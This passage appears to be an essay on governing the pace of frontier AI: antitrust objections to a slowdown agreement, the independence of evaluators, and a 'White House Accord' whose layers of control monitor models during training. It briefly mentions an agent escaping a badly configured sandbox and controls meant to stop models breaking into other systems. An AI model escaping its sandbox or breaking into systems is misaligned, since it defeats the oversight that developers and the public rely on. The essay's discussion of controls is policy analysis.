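David Sacks, who helps lead the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes at length, he argued that the two companies have a duopoly at the frontier and a growing lead, so neither needs anyone's permission. He also argued that trading some power for reliability is good business, because the companies would face enormous product liability if their models enabled a serious cyberattack, and customers already punish unpredictable models. He saw no reason for Anthropic and OpenAI's preferred evaluators to police companies that were not at the frontier.

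This is a strong argument against making a company's caution depend on a waiver. It is weaker on what happens when a third developer refuses to slow down, and Sacks thought China was unlikely to join a global agreement. He also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the two companies "to agree not to build it". Following that advice literally would mean making the kind of agreement that the four subscribers are suing over.

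*The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (Il Foglio, 2026) distinguishes Amodei's first step from the others. Anthropic spends money and gives up secrecy by letting evaluators in, which makes the promise credible, whereas the second and third steps also bind its competitors. The Italian newspaper doubts that an agreement on the pace of technology is needed to stop an agent from escaping a badly configured sandbox. It would prefer certified test environments, rapid incident reports and full liability for negligent releases. These remedies are well suited to dealing with the Hugging Face attack, but they do little about recursive self-improvement.

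Critics on the left and right distrust the companies for overlapping reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, though they still want a structure for safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Karpf notes that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that the cost of new rules will fall most heavily on young companies and perhaps on open models, which could become Anthropic's most serious competition. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules written "by a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

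The evaluators' independence is another concern. The American Conservative reports that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. A contract that large gives Accenture a reason to go easy on Anthropic, though neither the contract nor METR's funding shows that an evaluator has hidden anything.

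A slowdown could also raise developers' profits without making anyone safer. Suppose five developers each saved $1 billion a quarter by doing less research and kept their subscription prices the same. Their combined profits would rise by $5 billion a quarter, whatever they did with the extra time. Outsiders would therefore need to see whether the companies spent that time and money on safety work.

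### Replies and safeguards

Amodei had answered part of the cartel charge in August, before his essay appeared. In a post that the newsletter The Code preserved, he said that he wanted to slow the very best models without constraining companies that were catching up. A cartel of incumbents would be unlikely to want this, because it would hurt the leaders' business. If the leaders' models improved by 2% a month under a limit, and a rival at 80% of their level kept improving by 5% a month, the rival would catch up in less than eight months.

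The reply works less well once the rival arrives. Exempting the rival from the limit would leave the danger in place, while including it would hold it to a ceiling that its competitors had helped to set. Amodei's September essay favours regulating every American frontier company, so the newcomer would presumably have to comply. Who sets the limit and how a new company can challenge it matter more than whether small companies are exempt at first.

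Felstead opposes a general exemption but would amend the research act to permit limits on output in response to a particular danger, such as a newly discovered ability. The process would be public, temporary and open to review. Congress allowed something similar in the Defense Production Act, which the government used to let companies coordinate supplies of masks and other medical goods during the Covid-19 pandemic. Federal officials had to chair the meetings that drew up the agreement, admit interested outsiders and keep a transcript. A version for AI could let any qualified developer join, which would answer part of Gomez's objection, and officials could stop any talk of prices or customers.

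Government involvement does not protect an agreement from antitrust law unless a statute authorizes it. In a 1940 case, oil companies defended a scheme to raise prices by arguing that the government had known and approved of it, and the Supreme Court ruled against them. Felstead thinks the simplest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when their models cross a defined threshold, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Companies may lawfully lobby together for such a statute. Their lobbying would raise the usual worries about regulatory capture, but legislators would at least have to vote on the limit in public.

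### The White House Accord

Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk of xAI, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They represented five of the seven frontier developers that Sexton counted in May, all except Mistral and DeepSeek. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

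Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the one-page text. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it does not break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
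4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law later. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it and it sets no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method. A company that advertised its four layers without having them might face a lawsuit, but for deceiving customers rather than for lacking the layers.

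The Accord does not limit the speed of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." It makes each company responsible for its own technology, which is close to the position of Zuckerberg, who called the Accord a starting point for industry standards. It includes part of Amodei's first step and leaves out the second. It therefore also carries little antitrust risk, at least while the regular meetings stick to standards. Its best feature may be that the first layer covers training, so it applies to models that no customer has seen.

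An executive order issued the same day gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence", which any later law would need. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee on AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it or what powers it would have.

Anthropic has taken the most visible action of any signatory by starting to work with embedded evaluators. It had promised to do so 17 days before the Accord, so the Accord probably had little influence on the decision. In late November, Amodei published a second essay with five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, notes that the assessments would come before training or internal use as well as before release. Such a law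 would bind rivals without an agreement between them, avoiding most of the antitrust problem.

Amodei also hopes that companies will copy one another without any agreement. He asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them to join. He says those employers soon take an interest in the practice. Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. That is a real sacrifice for a company to make on its own, but six weeks is only about a ninth of a year, the shorter end of the "extra year or two" Amodei wrote of.
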